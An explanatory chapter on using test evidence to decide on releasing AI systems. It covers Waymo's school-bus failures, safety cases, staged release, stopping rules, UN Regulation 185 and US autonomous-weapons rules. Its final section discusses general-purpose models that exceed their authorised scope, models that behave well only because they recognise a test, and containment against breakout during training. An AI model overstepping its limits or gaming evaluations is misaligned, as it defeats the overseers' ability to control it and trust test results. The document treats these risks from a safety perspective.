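American drivers must stop when a school bus is letting children on or off. McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) recounts that in 2025 a Waymo passed a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop sign and crossing arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. In December, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to correct the software, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

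Austin's school district counted at least 19 such incidents and demanded that Waymo stop operating during school-bus hours, according to KFI AM 640's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation* (2026). The district said five of them happened after Waymo updated its software to fix the problem. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry. Cummings has suggested that a faulty update may have caused the behaviour in the first place. Waymo did not address this directly, but said every major update goes through rigorous testing.

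When a car illegally passes a stopped school bus, the crash rate changes only if the car hits someone. Waymo could therefore truthfully report 82% fewer injury crashes while its cars repeatedly broke a rule that protects children.

The 19 incidents show that Waymo's tests before release did not ensure that its cars would stop for school buses. One clear case would have been enough to show this, but the repeated incidents also make a defect in a single car an unlikely explanation. The incidents after the update show that the first repair was inadequate, as was whatever test Waymo used to check it. Engineers can turn each incident into a test case for later versions.

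The incidents do not show how often the cars fail, because nobody has published how many stopped buses they met. If there were 200, the failure rate would be about 10%, and if there were 20,000, it would be about 0.1%. The incidents also do not show that Waymos are worse than people. State school-transport officials estimate that people illegally pass American school buses tens of millions of times a year. A comparison would need both rates for the same streets, from cameras that record every vehicle approaching a stopped bus. The number of known cases also depends on whether buses have cameras. Austin's school district had video of the incidents, but a city without bus cameras might have had just as many and recorded none.

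It can also be hard to compare a system with a human driver in a single crash. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off, causing minor injuries. Waymo says that the car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour and that, according to its model, a fully attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14. The Robot Report notes that this is hard to verify because the company has not released a video. Even if the estimate is right, it covers only how quickly an attentive driver would have braked, and not whether the car should already have been going more slowly outside a school during drop-off, as a careful driver might have been.

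## How test results enter the decision to release

Crash records like Waymo's exist only after a system is in use, so whoever decides on its release has to rely on test scores, simulations and engineering judgement, and plan for faults the tests missed. Engineers often set out their reasons for release in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

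### A small safety case

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. It also explains why the evidence supports the claims, so a reviewer can identify any step that fails.

Suppose careful drivers overlook one stop sign in 10,000, and a manufacturer wants to claim that its car does no worse. The car has a camera that detects signs and a map that shows 95% of them. If the camera and the map fail independently, the camera can miss 0.2% of signs, because 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001. Dong and colleagues recommend this kind of calculation, called fault-tree analysis, for turning a target for the whole system into targets for its parts. They suggest checking the overall target against human performance or existing systems, so the requirement to do as well as people can become part of a safety case.

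The top claim for the camera component could be that, in use, it misses at most 0.2% of stop signs without warning the car. Its operational design domain is public streets in Germany, as in the earlier example.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Data: the test images represent German streets and have correct labels | Sampling records, traffic counts, a second labelling of a random sample |
| Performance: the camera misses at most 0.15% of signs in Germany | No more than about 105 misses in 100,000 locked test images |
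| Scope: at most 0.05% of uses fall outside the domain | Location records from existing cars, expert estimates |
| Monitoring: the manufacturer would notice a rise in misses and act in time | A rehearsal with a deliberately weakened detector, named staff with authority to stop the fleet |

The test result supports only the performance claim. The score does not show whether all the images came from Bavaria, how often drivers cross into France, or whether anyone would respond to a rise in misses.

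The test also can't support the assumption that the camera and the map fail independently. A temporary roadworks sign is probably missing from the map, and it may also look unusual. If the camera misses 2% of the signs that the map lacks, the car misses one sign in 1,000, ten times the target, even if the camera's overall miss rate is still 0.2%.

Kläs and colleagues propose that the manufacturer argue both that the system meets the numerical target and that the risk has been reduced as far as is reasonably practicable. Without the second argument, the manufacturer could leave in place a fault it could easily fix, because the failure rate was still under the limit. The manufacturer also writes the safety case and wants it to succeed, so someone independent needs to look for its weakest step.

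### Adding up the failures

The earlier formula p(1 − q) + q limits the overall failure rate, given the failure rate p within the scope and the share q of uses outside it. Kläs and colleagues extend this formula to cars that catch some failures as they happen and respond by slowing down or asking the driver to take over. If the car catches a share d of the failures within the scope and recognises a share e of the uses outside it, the limit becomes

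p(1 − q)(1 − d) + q(1 − e).

(The published version omits the product pqd, which is tiny here.)

In their worked example, a monitor catches 85 of about 200 missed signs, which supports a value for d of at least 30% with 99.99% confidence. Half of the uses outside the scope are abroad, and satellite positioning detects 99% of those, so e is 49.5%. Each addition changes the highest failure rate the camera can have on the test images:

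| What the safety case includes | Highest permitted failure rate |
|---|---|
| Uses outside the scope | 0.15% |
| ...and a monitor for missed signs | 0.21% |
| ...and satellite positioning | 0.25% |
| ...and wrong labels on 0.1% of the test images | 0.15% |

The last row shows the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a missed sign. One wrong label in 1,000 would then cancel the entire gain from the two monitors.

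Some cars could also carry software that checks whether a picture looks different from the test images. Kläs and colleagues recommend using such software but doubt that it should count in the calculation, because measuring how well it works would require a representative sample of everything outside the scope, which nobody has.

The estimate of q can matter more than the test. If 0.3% of uses fell outside the scope and the car recognised none of them, even a camera that never missed a German sign could not meet the 0.2% target.

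### Running the system silently

Before a system affects anyone, its developer can run it silently, meaning that it receives live cases but the people making the decisions don't see its answers. At a hospital, this tests the system on that hospital's own patients, scanners and software. A hospital could have used a silent run to learn how well Epic's sepsis model worked on its patients before any doctor received an alert.

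The correct answers may still be missing. Suppose a clinic runs System A silently while its physicians screen 2,000 people, of whom 100 are sick. At the earlier rates, the system flags 200 people and the physicians flag 140. If 85 people are on both lists, the system alone flags 115. The clinic would normally send those 115 home without a biopsy, though perhaps 15 of them are sick. It could ask a second physician to examine all 115, which would protect these patients and supply some of the missing answers, but the system would then influence care.

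Silent running also can't show how people respond to the system's advice, which made a large difference in the Thai eye clinics and the chatbot experiment. For a car, it can't show what would have happened if the system had acted differently from the human driver. If the system had braked earlier, for example, the driver behind might have reacted, and the rest of the recording might have been different.

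### Staged release and stopping rules

In a staged release, the system first serves a small number of people, and the developer expands its use only if the results meet conditions set in advance. If a fault in a medical system harms one patient in 1,000, a first stage with 3,000 patients has a 95% chance of including at least one case, and on average three patients come to harm. Releasing the system to a million patients at once could harm 1,000. But a fault that harms one patient in 100,000 has only a 3% chance of appearing in the first stage, so the developer has to keep monitoring the system as its use expands.

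A stopping rule states which results will lead to withdrawal. Suppose a clinic reviews System A after every 50 cancers. The system normally misses 10% of them, and the clinic wants to know if the miss rate rises to 20%.

| Withdraw the system if it misses | Chance of withdrawal if it still misses 10% | Chance of withdrawal if it now misses 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more of the 50 | 12% | 81% |
| 10 or more of the 50 | 2% | 56% |

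The stricter rule catches a decline sooner, but over ten reviews it has a 73% chance of withdrawing a system that has not changed, compared with 22% for the other rule. The choice depends on how much harm the clinic would do by switching off a good system.

Both rules depend on knowing which cancers the system missed, and some of these may take two years to be discovered. Other signals appear sooner. For example, when the share of patients who set off Epic's sepsis alerts more than doubled at the start of the pandemic, hospitals could have seen the change within days. Such a change does not prove that the system has become worse, but it is a good reason to check. The rule should also specify who can switch the system off, because a clinic that depends on it will be tempted to explain away bad results.

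Some people object that staged release is an experiment on the public. Women invited to the Swedish breast-screening trial could decline, but a cyclist cannot opt out of sharing a street with a driverless taxi. The usual reply is that every release carries some unknown risk, and a staged one exposes fewer people before a fault appears.

That reply is an argument against releasing the system to everyone at once, but it does not address the case for more testing first. Judging by Kalra and Paddock's mileage figures, further testing before release may reveal little more about rare failures. Even so, people on the streets where the system is first used bear a risk that mostly benefits people elsewhere. This is a reason to keep a human supervisor in the car during the first stage, publish the stopping rules and compensate anyone injured without requiring proof of fault.

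### Rules for updates

A decision to release covers only the version that the developer tested. Developers can decide in advance which changes require a new test, which cases the test will include and what result would block the update. In October 2026, for example, the AEGIS framework from Karolinska Institutet, a Swedish medical university, set out such rules.

The developer should compare each new version not only with the previous one but also with the one originally approved, or with a fixed human baseline. If the only comparison is with the previous version, and each update may lower sensitivity by one percentage point, ten updates can take System A from 90% to 80% without failing a test. The test should include the cases that earlier versions got wrong, such as stopped school buses, and a fresh random sample, because fixing one error may cause others elsewhere.

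The safety case can become outdated even if the software stays the same. Dong and colleagues describe proposals to update safety cases continuously as monitoring data arrive. If location records showed that 0.1% of the camera's uses fell outside its scope, twice the original estimate, its permitted failure rate without the monitors would drop from 0.15% to 0.1%.

### UN Regulation No. 185

The draft UN regulation on automated driving makes a safety case central to approval. The manufacturer must argue, with evidence, that its system meets the regulation's human-driver standard, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A national approval authority then reviews the argument.

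A parallel text, the Global Technical Regulation, has the same technical basis but is a non-binding template for a wider group of countries, including the United States, Canada and China. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), manufacturers would have to describe the operational design domain, including its roads, weather, lighting and other traffic. They would support the safety case with simulations, track tests and driving on real roads, and show that the simulations are credible. Authorities could demand demonstrations, audits or further tests.

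The template sets no numerical pass mark, so it can accommodate different designs but relies heavily on the reviewer's judgement. It is therefore hard to fit into American law, which requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective and lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked the public about possible conflicts with American standards. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not adopt the text as a regulation.

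Under the template, manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles after release, report safety-relevant events to the authorities and use what they learn to revise their hazard analysis. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the draft guidance for both texts, contains reporting templates and thresholds for critical events. The definition of a reportable event matters as much as the duty to report, because a manufacturer that counted only collisions would miss a car that illegally passed a school bus.

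Countries that apply the binding regulation recognise each other's approvals. At a meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether a provision on the competencies of approval authorities would also apply to authorities that receive an approval from another country. According to UNECE, the British representative answered that it would apply only to authorities that grant approvals. A country may therefore depend on a foreign authority to notice if a safety case contains too little evidence from roads like its own.

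In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology. That seems right, since approval would show only that an authority had accepted the manufacturer's argument.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

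The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the directive to 2012 and its latest update to January 2023. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending, but a new version may have replaced the 2023 one by now.

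The directive's 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is a different kind of human standard from the one for cars and from Arkin's test, which requires a weapon to make as few errors as soldiers do. A weapon that made fewer errors than soldiers could still fail the directive's standard if its commanders did not understand when it would attack.

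The weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt to it. Testing it on a random sample of past targets is not enough, because the enemy influences which cases it will encounter. If a weapon misidentifies one vehicle in 1,000 because of an unusual paint pattern, an opponent who discovers this can paint every vehicle that way. If the weapon cannot stay within the intended time and area, the directive also requires it to end its attack or ask an operator, much as the car checks whether it is still in Germany. Changes to how the system operates, including those made through machine learning, require new tests.

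Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need, but the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary on 12 June about the risks of a rapid update to the rules, including that it might shorten testing or limit human judgement. His letter predates any new text, so it is not evidence that the rules have become weaker.

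There is also disagreement about which systems need this review. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone that carries out the attack. A narrower definition could leave the most consequential decisions outside the senior review.

A safety case also has to state what the system will be used for. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the defense secretary ordered a policy in January requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. A supplier that had tested a model only for summarising reports would have no evidence about most of those uses.

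### Developers of general-purpose models

A company that develops a general-purpose model usually decides for itself whether the test results justify release. For example, a company might drop a planned release because its internal tests show that the new model does not reliably keep to what it is authorised to do.

A model that can run programs and use other software may exceed its authority on its own, whereas a camera leaves its operational design domain when someone drives it across a border. If a model did exceed its authority, that would undermine the assumption that the rest of its safety case depends on, and high scores on the tasks it was given would not make up for it.

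Internal tests of whether a model oversteps its authority are better grounds for refusing a release than for approving one. A model that oversteps in a realistic test could probably do so in use, while one that behaves well may have recognised the test. However, a failure in a very artificial test may also be weak evidence about real use.

A company that gives up a planned launch in this way lets its tests influence its decisions. But it still judges its own model and can change its standard when a competitor releases something better, whereas No. 185 would require an outside authority to accept the safety case. If the company publishes its pass marks before testing, outsiders can at least see whether it has kept to them.

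A developer could also write a safety case before continuing a training run. A model that uses tools during training can cause harm long before anyone considers releasing it, and some evaluations in 2026 affected outside systems. The safety case's top claim might be that the model cannot reach any computer outside its test environment. Its sub-claims would cover how the network is isolated, how the model's actions are monitored and whether staff can stop the run. Evidence could come from deliberate attempts to break out, which the developer would have to repeat during the run because training keeps changing the model.
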